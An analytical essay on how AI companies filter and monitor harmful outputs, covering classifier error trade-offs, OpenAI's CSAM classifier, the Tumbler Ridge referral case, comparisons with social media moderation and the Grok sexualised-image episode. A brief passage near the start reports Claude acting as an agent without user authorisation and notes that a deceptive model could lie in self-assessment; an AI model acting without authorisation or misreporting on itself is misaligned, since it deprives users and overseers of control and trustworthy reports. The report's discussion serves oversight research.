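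This method seems best suited to misuse that continues for days or weeks. Zhang and colleagues say that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. According to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to NCMEC. In September it helped expose a group that was using Claude to write scripts for investment scams in which the fraudster first wins the victim's trust or affection. Stopping such a group on the third day prevents most of the damage, but a report the next morning may come too late to help a suicidal person who got a dangerous answer at midnight.

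A model that was trying to deceive people might also lie in its self-assessment. Self-assessment therefore protects less well against misconduct by the model than against misuse by its users. It has still recorded some cases in which Claude acted as an agent without the user's authorisation.

### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

People who review suspected CSAM look at the worst material in moderation, and a mistake can leave a child with an abuser or wreck an innocent parent's life through a false accusation. Companies first use hash matching, which compares an image with digital fingerprints of abusive images that investigators have verified. This reliably finds copies of known images but cannot recognise new ones, so companies also need classifiers.

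Developers build these classifiers in two ways. One combines a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, which avoids training on illegal images. The other trains a classifier on real abuse material under strict controls. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that the second kind can catch images the first misses, such as those where the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. OpenAI took the second approach for the classifier it released in November 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues describe how a partnership with NCMEC allowed OpenAI to train and test the model on access-controlled data from past cases.

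A test on past cases can measure recall, because investigators have already established which images are abusive. It is a poor guide to precision in use, because abusive images make up a different share of ordinary uploads. OpenAI therefore also evaluated the classifier on live uploads, and partner companies tried it on their own services.

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America reports that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first result. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 of them were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find 200. The share of flagged images that were abusive would rise from 20% to about 38%, and reviewers would receive 320 harmless images instead of 800.

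This is a large improvement, but the comparison leaves out any abusive images that both tools missed. OpenAI's evaluation could also have produced many more or far fewer flags than the example, with very different precision, and still have given a 48% reduction.

Three partners reported results that sound comparable but measure different things:

| Partner | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
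| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision, for the highest scores only |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to a penalty |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall, for one kind of material |

The 72% is encouraging for material that no hash list contains. The remaining 28% may include known abuse images, images that broke some other rule, and innocent images. The 72% would probably be lower if fal had included lower-scoring flags. The ban rate at invideo AI is harder to interpret, because staff might find an image abusive but be unable to connect it to an account, or might ban someone for a different offence they noticed during the review.

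None of these results would justify reporting people to the authorities without a human check, and the rules for access to the classifier reflect this. ROOST, a group that offers free moderation software, explains in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that an organisation must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC before OpenAI will approve its access. The classifier is free, so a small company's main expense is likely to be finding people who can review the content.

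### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, one of OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for reporting at the time.

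In February 2026, the person who had held the account carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for finding returning banned users had missed. OpenAI then reported the second account to the police.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting. Two days later, on February 26, 2026, the company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), set out what had happened in a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for artificial intelligence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months earlier to refine its referral criteria. The new criteria allow for the possibility that a dangerous person may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot.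 Under these criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks of the thresholds that trigger automated flags. OpenAI would work with the Canadian government on further changes to the criteria.

In this case, the classifier correctly picked out one account among hundreds of millions, and the reviewers agreed that the user had broken the rules. If there was a failure, it came at the next step, because a threshold that requires imminent planning will exclude someone who attacks eight months later, even if reviewers apply it perfectly. The reviewers may have read the evidence reasonably in June, and the threshold may still have been the wrong rule.

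A ban alone was also a weak response to a person who might kill. The company could no longer monitor the person through that account, it had not alerted anyone who could visit them or check for weapons, and they could still use ChatGPT through a second account.

It is less clear that a referral would have prevented the shooting. OpenAI did not reveal in its letter what the user wrote, so outsiders cannot judge how alarming it was or what the police could lawfully have done about it. The statement that OpenAI would refer the case today means little unless we know how many harmless people the same criteria would catch, because anyone can write a rule after the fact that covers a known attacker.

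If OpenAI had already relaxed its criteria before February, as the letter seems to imply, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence. That group would have been small compared with the number of flags each day, and it included the June account.

### Should companies refer more people to the police?

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, or slightly more than two a day. ChatGPT has over 900 million users, so this is roughly one referral for every four million of them. Judging whether the threshold for referral is right would also require knowing how many of the people referred posed a real danger, and how many dangerous people the reviewers considered but did not refer.

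The main argument for a lower threshold is that the police can find out things the company cannot. A reviewer sees a conversation, while an officer may be able to check whether the person owns a gun, has made threats before or has just lost a job at the place they wrote about. On this view, a referral is a request for someone better informed to take a look, so the company should not have to be nearly certain before making one.

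False alarms are the main objection. Suppose that in one quarter, reviewers consider 10,000 accounts with violent content, and ten of the users will go on to attack someone. These are invented results for two thresholds:

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| People referred | 200 | 2,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 4 | 8 |
| Other people referred | 196 | 1,992 |
| Future attackers not referred | 6 | 2 |

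The lower threshold adds 1,800 referrals, which include four more attackers, or one in every 450. Police will not stop every attacker they hear about, but if they stop one in four, the extra referrals prevent one attack.

Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how police respond to a referral. If an officer spends an hour on each referral checking records and then closes the file, 1,800 hours of work to prevent a mass shooting looks like an excellent use of police time. If armed officers arrive at the homes of 1,796 people who were writing fiction, venting about a boss or going through a mental health crisis, some of those visits will end badly. A company that refers users in many countries has little control over how police respond.

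Human review also intrudes on users' privacy, even when nobody is sent to their home. People use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend, as Cox points out, and many would not expect an employee to read what they write, let alone the police. Some who have violent thoughts might stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could have calmed them down or directed them to help. Others might switch to a model running on their own computer, where no company can see their conversations. Nobody has good figures for how many people would do either.

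European law also limits a company's ability to read conversations without telling users. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects the data is responsible for telling users. Telling them seems right regardless of the law, though it probably makes more of them hold back.

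OpenAI could lower the score at which its classifier flags a conversation, or it could lower the bar for referral. The first change would send reviewers many more innocent conversations, and it would not have changed the outcome in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the classifier had already flagged the account. The second would affect only people whose conversations staff have already read and found alarming. The case for the second change is much stronger, especially for users the company has banned for violence. It would be stronger still if OpenAI published what happened after its referrals, at least as totals.

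Besides the police, a company can alert people close to the user. ChatGPT's parental controls can notify a parent when the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager, without showing the parent the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or caregiver. This suits a suicidal person who has agreed in advance to let a sister, for example, be told. It offers little protection against a person planning an attack, who is unlikely to sign up and might nominate the intended victim.

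### Workload, accuracy and distress

In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI says that "a small team" reviews threats to others. Its members are trained in the company's policies and can ban accounts. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* gives a bleaker account of a tiny group that has to search through millions of messages and cannot keep up. One former reviewer, whom the story calls Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

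A review team that is even slightly too small will fall further behind every day until the company hires more people, raises the threshold or stops reading some of the flags. For example, a team of 50 could read 12,000 flags a day at two minutes each. If 13,000 arrived every day, the backlog would reach 30,000 after a month, and a new case would wait two and a half days. Ranking can move the most urgent cases to the front, but then the others wait even longer.

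AI companies have published very little about how often their reviewers are right. Even a low error rate matters, because most of what reviewers read is harmless. Suppose reviewers at the hypothetical service judge 95% of harmful outputs and 95% of harmless ones correctly. They confirm 9,025 of the 9,500 harmful outputs in the queue and dismiss 475. They also wrongly confirm about 5,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. More than a third of the outputs they confirm as harmful are harmless, and their wrong dismissals raise the number of missed harmful outputs from the classifier's 500 to 975.

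Reviewers with less time will probably do worse. If the service hired 228 people instead of 456, each flag would get one minute, and someone who has just dismissed ten harmless outputs may dismiss the next one without reading to the end. A company can measure such errors by giving the same case to two reviewers or by adding cases with known answers to the queue. For bans and referrals, a second reader seems worth the cost. If two reviewers each wrongly confirmed 5% of harmless cases and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly confirm the same case 0.25% of the time.

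The work can also harm the people who do it. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, found difficult conditions among outsourced workers hired to help make ChatGPT less toxic. That investigation is almost four years old and does not show what reviewers earn or how their employers treat them now. The risk from the material itself remains. One reason Rodriguez and colleagues give for using child-safety classifiers is that seeing large amounts of traumatic content endangers investigators' mental health.

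Better classifiers do not automatically reduce that danger. OpenAI's new CSAM classifier would send reviewers about half as many images, but it would mostly remove harmless ones, leaving roughly the same number of abusive images to review. If a company then cut its review team in half, each remaining reviewer would see about twice as many abusive images per shift. If it kept the whole team and shortened the time each person spends on such images, their total exposure would stay the same, but they would have more of the day to recover.

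## How this compares with moderating social media

Social media companies had to decide how many mistakes to tolerate long before generative AI chatbots existed. A platform such as Facebook, YouTube or X stores and distributes what its users post. Classifiers scan posts as they arrive or afterwards, users report posts they object to, and human moderators review some of the flagged and reported posts. The company can remove a post, label it, show it to fewer people, stop it from earning advertising money or hide it in one country.

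The legal scholar Evelyn Douek reports in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that in the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content, or about 1.1 million a day, not counting spam and fake accounts. YouTube removed over 9.3 million videos. These figures exclude content the platforms examined but took no action on.

AI companies and social media platforms use similar tools to filter similar material. Whether the platforms' standard would be too strict or too lenient for AI companies depends on how a model's answer differs from a post. A stricter standard here means letting through fewer harmful outputs, even if the filter wrongly blocks more harmless ones, and a looser standard means the opposite.

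### Who is speaking

A platform that removes a post silences the person who wrote it, whereas an AI company that blocks its own model's answer doesn't stop anyone from publishing their own words. Wrongly blocking an answer therefore seems to do less damage than wrongly removing a post, which supports a stricter standard for AI outputs.

Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) make the philosophical case for this in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, although they write about AI content on social media, not about chatbots. They ask whether platforms need special rules for such content, and they reject a ban because platforms cannot reliably detect it and much of it is valuable. They favour labels but expect people with bad intentions to leave them off. A fake sexual image also harms the person it shows even when it is labelled.

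They also reject separate rules for AI content. One of their examples, based on an answer from Google's AI search summaries in May 2024, is a post claiming that geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day. If readers don't know where the claim came from, it is equally likely to mislead them whether a person or a model wrote it. Platforms should therefore judge both by the same rules, according to the harm the content may do.

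Fisher and colleagues' argument changes when a bot posts the content itself. A bot has no right to free speech, so a platform only has to weigh the audience's interest in seeing the content against the interests of the people it would harm, which makes restrictions easier to justify. A bot has no moral duties either, so Fisher and colleagues assign those duties to people. They say developers should install safeguards and improve training data, and whoever sets up a bot account should monitor it.

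In a private chat, however, the person asking is the audience and often partly the author. Someone who asks a chatbot to help word a complaint about a sexual assault and gets a block notice loses some help with expressing themselves. The argument for strictness is therefore weaker when the model drafts or edits for a person than when it produces something harmful unprompted.

Howard has since repeated the case against special rules in *How should social media platforms regulate AI-generated content?*, an episode of the podcast Ethics Untangled. Branda (2025), a reply published in *Generated Intelligence*, is meant to complement the argument more than to refute it. Branda moves from platform rules to how language models change people's judgement, identity and sense of responsibility, particularly in healthcare. If Branda is right, a patient who has confided in a chatbot for weeks might be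 more influenced by its advice to stop taking a medicine than by the same advice in a stranger's post. That would be a reason to treat the two differently even under a rule based only on harm.

A social media platform and an AI company could define harmful content, such as threats, in the same way and still have good reasons to accept different miss rates.

### Changing the source

A social media platform can warn its users, ban them or make sharing harder, but it has no direct control over what they create. An AI company can change what its model produces by retraining it, rewriting its standing instructions or switching off a feature that people abuse. The company therefore partly determines how much harmful material its filter has to catch, which seems the strongest reason to hold it to a stricter standard.

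Moderating social media and filtering AI outputs differ in degree. Platforms influence what people write by choosing which posts their algorithms promote. AI companies can't control what people ask for, and training doesn't reliably prevent harmful outputs. Fisher and colleagues also point out that people can remove the safeguards from open models, so a company can't fix an open model for everyone after releasing it.

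### Timing, audience and context

Social media platforms mostly publish content before reviewing it. Logic, a technology magazine, described having a moderator check every item in advance as practically impossible at this scale. Classifiers have since made much earlier checks possible, but people still see some of the harmful material. Douek cites a 2019 statement by YouTube's chief executive that over 75% of the content its machines removed had no views, which means that up to a quarter had been viewed at least once.

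An AI company can hold back every answer until its filter has finished, so it can prevent harm that a social media platform can often only cut short. That supports a stricter standard for how much harmful content the filter may miss. But a platform can have a person review a doubtful post, and can leave the post up or hold it back in the meantime. A chatbot's users can't wait for a reviewer, so the filter's decision is usually final, and if a strict threshold wrongly blocks an answer, nobody corrects the mistake in time to help.

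AI answers in private chats have a smaller audience than social media posts, which is a reason to filter them less strictly. If a filter misses 500 hateful posts that average 1,000 views each, people see hateful material 500,000 times, compared with 500 times if it misses 500 hateful answers in private chats. Many of the people who see those answers asked for them. An insult to an ethnic group in a private chat reaches none of its members unless the user passes it on.

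This reasoning works for insults and propaganda but fails for instructions. Instructions for suicide or making a weapon can do harm even if only one person reads them. A private chat also has no bystanders who could report the answer or argue with it. If a model has learned something false about a drug, it may repeat the mistake to thousands of people, each of whom sees only one answer.

AI companies usually have more context than social media platforms. *Is Content Moderation Even Possible?* (Today's General Counsel, 2021) quotes the technology journalist Mike Masnick as saying that junior moderators often have only a few seconds for each item, so they lose the context. A chatbot's filter can read the whole conversation, which is a reason to expect it to block less harmless content and let less harmful content through.

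A company filtering its model's outputs can't see how the user will use them. A moderator who finds a hateful cartoon on a platform can see whether the poster endorses or condemns it, but a company whose model drafts a fake bank email can't tell whether the user will send it to a pensioner or show it to new staff as a warning. When nearly everyone who asks has a harmless purpose, this uncertainty supports a looser standard, unless a single misuse would be catastrophic.

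### Notice and appeal

The European Union's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires a platform that removes a user's post to explain why. Unless the platform is a small company, it must also handle complaints and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement. A successful appeal restores the post, and the author may still get most of the benefit they wanted from it.

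Appeals are much less useful for blocked AI answers than for deleted social media posts. By the time anyone upholds one, the user has probably rephrased the question or found the answer elsewhere. Being able to try again makes a wrongful block less harmful than a wrongful deletion, but it doesn't help people who don't know how to rephrase or who needed the information at once. On balance, weak appeals are a reason to filter less strictly, or at least to audit blocks more carefully.

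Douek argues that procedural protection should depend on the consequences of the decision. Removing someone's account requires more protection than attaching a link to every post that mentions 5G. By the same reasoning, an AI company could reasonably offer just a feedback button when it blocks an answer, but it should offer a proper appeal when it bans someone.

Appeals also help only the users who are notified. A woman whose classmate generates a fake nude of her can report it if he posts it on a platform, but not if it stays in his chat history. People outside a conversation have no way to complain about its outputs, which supports a stricter standard for outputs that harm them.

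### Can moderation at scale be done well?

Douek's main example of unavoidable error is Facebook's ban on ads for medical face masks, introduced in March 2020 to stop people from profiting from the pandemic. Facebook's automated systems obstructed volunteers sewing masks for medical workers, while scammers' mask ads continued to run. A stricter setting would have let fewer banned ads through but caused more wrongful removals. The company scaled back the ban in June.

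Douek draws two principles from cases like this. Proportionality means weighing a person's interest in speaking against other interests, such as safety, and requiring stronger reasons for harsher measures. Probability means accepting that a platform will get some decisions wrong, and deciding which error rates are reasonable and which kind of error is preferable. During the pandemic, platforms knowingly accepted more mistakes than usual because they judged that moderating too little would be worse.

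The main objection comes from the American tradition of free speech, which resists sacrificing one person's lawful speech for the general good. Someone whose post is wrongly removed will not feel compensated by an improvement in the platform's average accuracy. Douek replies that platforms handle too many posts to decide every case correctly. Even courts, which spend months on a case, get speech decisions wrong.

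Douek's account of probability also applies to AI outputs, because an AI company's classifier also produces misses and wrongful blocks. The objection applies less strongly, because the blocked words belong to nobody. Besides choosing between these errors, an AI company can reduce the number of harmful items its model produces, which platforms mostly cannot do with their users' posts.

Suppose the company behind the hypothetical service retrains its model so that only 1 in 100,000 outputs is harmful, instead of 1 in 10,000. It can then do much better than by moving the threshold alone:

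| Change | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model and threshold | 500 | 99,990 |
| Original model, lower threshold | 100 | 999,900 |
| Retrained model, original threshold | 50 | 99,999 |
| Retrained model, higher threshold | 200 | 10,000 |

With the retrained model and a higher threshold, both errors fall by more than half. The calculation assumes that the remaining harmful outputs are no harder to spot, which looks optimistic given OpenAI's image tests. It also doesn't count any useful answers that the retrained model refuses to write. Still, an AI company that says it must accept its miss rate to avoid wrongful blocks has left out the option of improving the model.

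Douek has since focused more on how regulators should oversee moderation. STLR Conversations (2022), a law podcast, summarises this view as treating platforms like government agencies, with rules set in advance for their accountability and transparency. This approach seems to suit AI companies at least as well, because someone who examined blocked answers one by one would never see the training decisions that determine how many harmful answers the model produces.

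*Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (Techdirt, 2019) is more pessimistic. It holds that content moderation at scale is impossible to do well, and compares this with the economist Kenneth Arrow's result that no voting system perfectly reflects what the public wants. Masnick gives several reasons. A platform upsets the people whose posts it removes, but if it removes nothing, it upsets people who dislike spam and harassment. Asking users to filter posts themselves burdens them. Many decisions require context and judgement, but large teams need fixed rules. And with enough posts, even an extremely accurate platform makes a huge number of mistakes every day.

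The last reason applies unchanged to chatbots, but the total number of mistakes doesn't show whether a filter is good. Most people would call a filter excellent if it was right 99.9999% of the time, but at 100 million outputs a day it would still make 100 mistakes, enough for daily bad news stories.

The argument about disagreement is weaker for private chats. A platform needs one decision about a post that millions of people may see, whereas a chatbot can use different settings for a novelist, a hospital and a twelve-year-old. Some companies already let business customers choose different settings. But no setting can resolve disputes about people outside the conversation. For example, a user who wants fake nude images of a colleague cannot consent on her behalf.

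Masnick's theorem, unlike Arrow's, has not been proved, and whether it is true depends on what "well" means. If "well" means without error or complaint, the claim is surely right, but it does not settle whether one wrongful block in a thousand is acceptable. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Masnick’s Impossibility Theorem* (2023), Masnick says that companies can do better and should not give up, and objects to politicians and journalists who expect a standard that nobody can reach.

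A further objection, from Gillespie (2020) in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, is that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, it is unclear that they should. For chatbots, this doubt applies best to decisions that can wait for a person, such as banning an account.

### How platforms report what remains

Platforms publish estimates of how much harmful material people see. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its measure prevalence. It samples views of content, has reviewers judge the content, and estimates how many of every 10,000 views were of content that broke a given rule. YouTube's equivalent, the violative view rate, is a single figure across its rules. For the last quarter of 2020, YouTube estimated it at 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views.

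Weighting by views rewards a platform for catching popular posts early. Suppose a small platform has a million views in a day and misses two violating posts, one seen 5 times and the other 995 times. The prevalence is 10 per 10,000 views. If moderators had removed the second post after 95 views, the prevalence would have been 1 per 10,000, even though the number of violating posts was the same. Weighting by views makes sense for a platform because the harm often depends on how far a post spreads.

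A view-weighted rate works poorly for private chats. Each answer usually has one viewer, so the rate is much the same as harmful exposure. It also leaves out views after an answer is shared outside the chat. A fake nude counts once, when its maker sees it in the chat, even if the whole school sees it later that day.

A company can also lower the rate without preventing any harm. If the hypothetical service shows 500 harmful outputs a day and its traffic doubles because of homework questions, exposure falls from 5 to 2.5 per million, but users still see 500 harmful outputs a day. The rate also doesn't show whether 50 harmful answers went to 50 curious people or to one person in crisis, for whom the fiftieth may be far more dangerous than the first. AI companies would do better to report the number of serious failures by type of harm, and how many users encountered them repeatedly.

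Estimating either figure also raises a privacy problem that platforms mostly avoid, because reviewers can sample public posts without intruding much on anyone.

Prevalence figures give little information about wrongful removals, so the DSA also requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Companies must also report how many complaints they received about their moderation decisions and how often they reversed those decisions. Very large platforms have to break down the accuracy figures by EU language, which could reveal that a classifier works in German but fails in Maltese.

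These reports are only partly comparable, because "error rate" can mean several things. If a platform counts only decisions it reversed on appeal, it leaves out wrongful removals that nobody contested and content it wrongly left up. The DSA's definition of hosting covers material that users provide, and a chatbot's own answers don't fit that definition well.

The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, but it does not set a maximum number of violating views. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* that scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had received billions of views in the EU. It objected to Meta's system, including weak tools for reporting scams and a failure to learn from earlier years. If the Commission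 confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In Britain, regulators can also demand unpublished data. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the three companies failed to persuade a court that requests for their moderation data were disproportionately burdensome.

### Meta's decision to accept more misses

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would loosen its moderation because it estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. It would limit its automatic searches to illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and rely on users to report less serious ones. It would also require more confidence before removing a post. In a rare acknowledgment for a company, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would catch less harmful material as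 a result.

Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 6–7 to 7–8 views per 10,000, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 6–7 to about 9. Later in the year, Meta reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct.

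This looks like the trade-off Meta had predicted, with far fewer wrongful removals but somewhat more views of harmful posts. But the figures come from Meta, and they do not isolate the effect of the decision. Meta attributed the rise in bullying partly to a surge of such posts in March. Mistakes would also have halved if Meta had removed half as many posts with the same precision. Meta had also loosened some of its rules at the same time, including those on immigration and gender, so prevalence no longer includes posts that the new rules allow, even if they hurt someone.

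Meta was at least open about the choice that Douek describes. It also kept the stricter approach for the most severe harms. An AI company could do the same by raising its threshold for blocking crude jokes and lowering it for suicide instructions. Meta never published a limit, such as a prevalence at which it would reverse the change.

### The Grok images

In the winter of 2025–26, one company both generated harmful images and hosted them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owned X and made Grok, a chatbot with a public account there. Users could reply to a photograph on X and ask Grok to change it. In late December, many began asking it to undress women and children or put them in sexual positions, and Grok posted the results publicly.

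Interest in Grok's images rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then until January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

Two estimates of the sexualised share used different methods. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models, one to find women and one to identify sexual content, on 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and counted 12,995 as sexualised, or 65%, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot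 Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Its estimate of about 3 million sexualised images includes men and children as well as women.

The estimates are compatible, given their different periods and definitions. The Center extrapolated its figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children from 101 in the sample, so sampling error alone allows a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The Center counted swimwear as revealing clothing, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not examine the prompts or original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 as a minimum number of CSAM images. The method cannot establish that, though even a small fraction of these totals would be a very serious failure.

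On January 8, X limited image creation with Grok on the platform to certain paying users, which reduced the number of images considerably. It added a further restriction on January 14, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. X said it would stop anyone from using Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual images privately.

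It is hard to think of a stronger case for a strict standard. X could have read each request and checked each image before posting it, and blocking an image would not have deleted anyone's own photograph. xAI could also change the model or switch off the feature. The best argument for leniency, that only one person sees a private answer, didn't apply because Grok posted the images in public. Masnick's argument that mistakes are inevitable is also weak here, because around half of the images were sexualised.

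In its response, X put responsibility on its users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Those users were to blame, but so was the company that supplied the tool and published its output. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

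Vergnolle also found that none of X's three risk reports assessed Grok, although the DSA requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. One report rated the spread of CSAM as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission disagreed, a platform could leave its most dangerous feature out of its risk assessment.

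Regulators have moved slowly. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026 and was still publishing updates on it in October. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

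X's own restrictions, though incomplete, arrived within about two weeks of Musk's post. Eleven months later, when Vergnolle wrote on December 3, the European Commission had still not ruled on whether X had broken the rules already in force. The Commission had fined X 120 million euros in late 2025, before the surge in Grok images, for breaches that included misleading blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that X is challenging that fine in court with the support of the US government. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the week Vergnolle's article appeared, and Vergnolle questions whether new rules are a better answer than enforcing the old ones.

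## Can any remaining harm be acceptable?

A company that knows its filter misses 500 harmful outputs a day and keeps the service running has accepted those misses. This doesn't settle whether the misses are acceptable, and people who disagree about that often mean different things by "acceptable".

### Four senses of "acceptable"

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) distinguishes whether people accept a harm, in the sense of putting up with it, from whether they ought to. The most commonly proposed limits below which a risk of death is of little concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Hansson reports these figures as levels that people accept and denies that they are objective or scientific limits. Similarly, the fact that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT doesn't show that its failures are justified, and many users have probably never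 heard of those failures. Taebi, in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, warns that policymakers who look only at social acceptance can overlook important ethical problems.

A harm can also be tolerable for now. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, defined tolerable risk in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect further reductions where possible. They find a risk acceptable when they are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". If 500 misses a day are tolerable but not acceptable in HSE's sense, the company still has to work on reducing them.

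A level of harm is acceptable on reflection if it still seems justified to someone who knows how bad the harm is, what the alternatives are, who is harmed and who benefits. This is the sense of "acceptable" that matters most when a company defends its filter.

Finally, a harm can be excusable, which is a judgment about blame made after the event. Hansson gives the example of an engineer who doesn't reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it, although the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, but most people would still say the engineer decided wrongly. Similarly, a company that never tests its filter and has a year without incidents has only been lucky. A company that tested its filter carefully may deserve little blame if the filter still missed an answer that contributed to a death, but that doesn't make the death acceptable.

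### The argument for a level above zero

The usual argument for letting some harm through has four premises:

1. Every filter makes mistakes.
2. Beyond some point, a company can reduce misses only by blocking more harmless outputs.
3. Wrongful blocks also cost people something.
4. It is possible to weigh these losses against each other.

By this argument, the best level of missed harm is above zero. Douek defends error rates on social media in much the same way.

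People who build filters mostly take the first three premises for granted. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, advises developers to plan for both kinds of mistake and to adjust their thresholds to avoid filtering too much. It also notes that safety classifiers often react too strongly to content about marginalised groups, so wrongful blocks harm some people more than others. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), a study based on moderation data from a live service, found that giving a model extra rules could make it flag harmless material. It recommends human review when a decision is uncertain or could have a large effect.

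The hypothetical service shows why zero remaining harm is usually a bad target. At its lowest threshold, the filter misses 100 harmful outputs a day and flags 999,900 harmless ones. If the only way to stop those last 100 is to block everything, the service would withhold another 98,990,100 harmless outputs a day, or about 990,000 for each additional harmful one it stops. Blocking everything would be worthwhile only if a single miss did more damage than about 990,000 wrongful blocks.

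The best level of remaining harm can be zero if a miss, meaning a harmful output that gets past the filter, is bad enough, or if people lose little by doing without the output. A working recipe for a deadly virus could well be bad enough, but a crude insult clearly is not. The argument that the best level is above zero therefore doesn't hold for every kind of harm. It also doesn't justify a company's current level, because a tenth of today's misses would also be above zero.

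### Could the company withhold the capability?

Every filter makes mistakes, but no one has to let harm through as a result. A company could remove a feature or decline to release a model, so that the model never produces the outputs a filter might miss.

Doing without something useful can also hurt people. Smith and Silva (2022), in *Vaccine risk vs. vaccine mandates*, discuss whether governments may require a vaccine that carries a risk of heart inflammation. They argue that a rule against ever imposing risk ignores the risks of doing nothing and would stop institutions from doing virtually anything. HSE similarly points out that there is no "nil risk", since people who avoid one activity face the risks of whatever they do instead. If a company withdrew a chatbot that answers medical questions, some users would ask a doctor, but others would ask an internet forum or nobody.

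This is a good reply to a proposal to withdraw a whole chatbot, but a weak one to a proposal to withdraw a narrow feature. Suppose an image service makes 10 million edits to photographs a day, and its filter misses 200 sexual fakes of real people. Ending all photo editing would block about 50,000 legitimate edits for each fake prevented. Suppose the company could instead stop the fakes by refusing any edit that puts a real person in underwear or swimwear, and that this would block 20,000 legitimate edits a day, or 100 for each fake. Most of those customers could use other software, so sparing someone a sexual fake seems clearly worth a hundred such inconveniences.

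A company that defends its misses by saying that no filter is perfect should therefore have tried narrowing its features first.

### What if better filters reduce both errors?

A better classifier can reduce both misses and wrongful blocks at once, as Li and colleagues' token-by-token classifier did. So it might seem that companies should improve their filters instead of deciding which mistakes to tolerate.

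Companies have to improve their filters and also choose a threshold for the best filter they have now. Some mistakes would survive any improvement, because people with harmful and harmless purposes can ask for the same thing in the same words.

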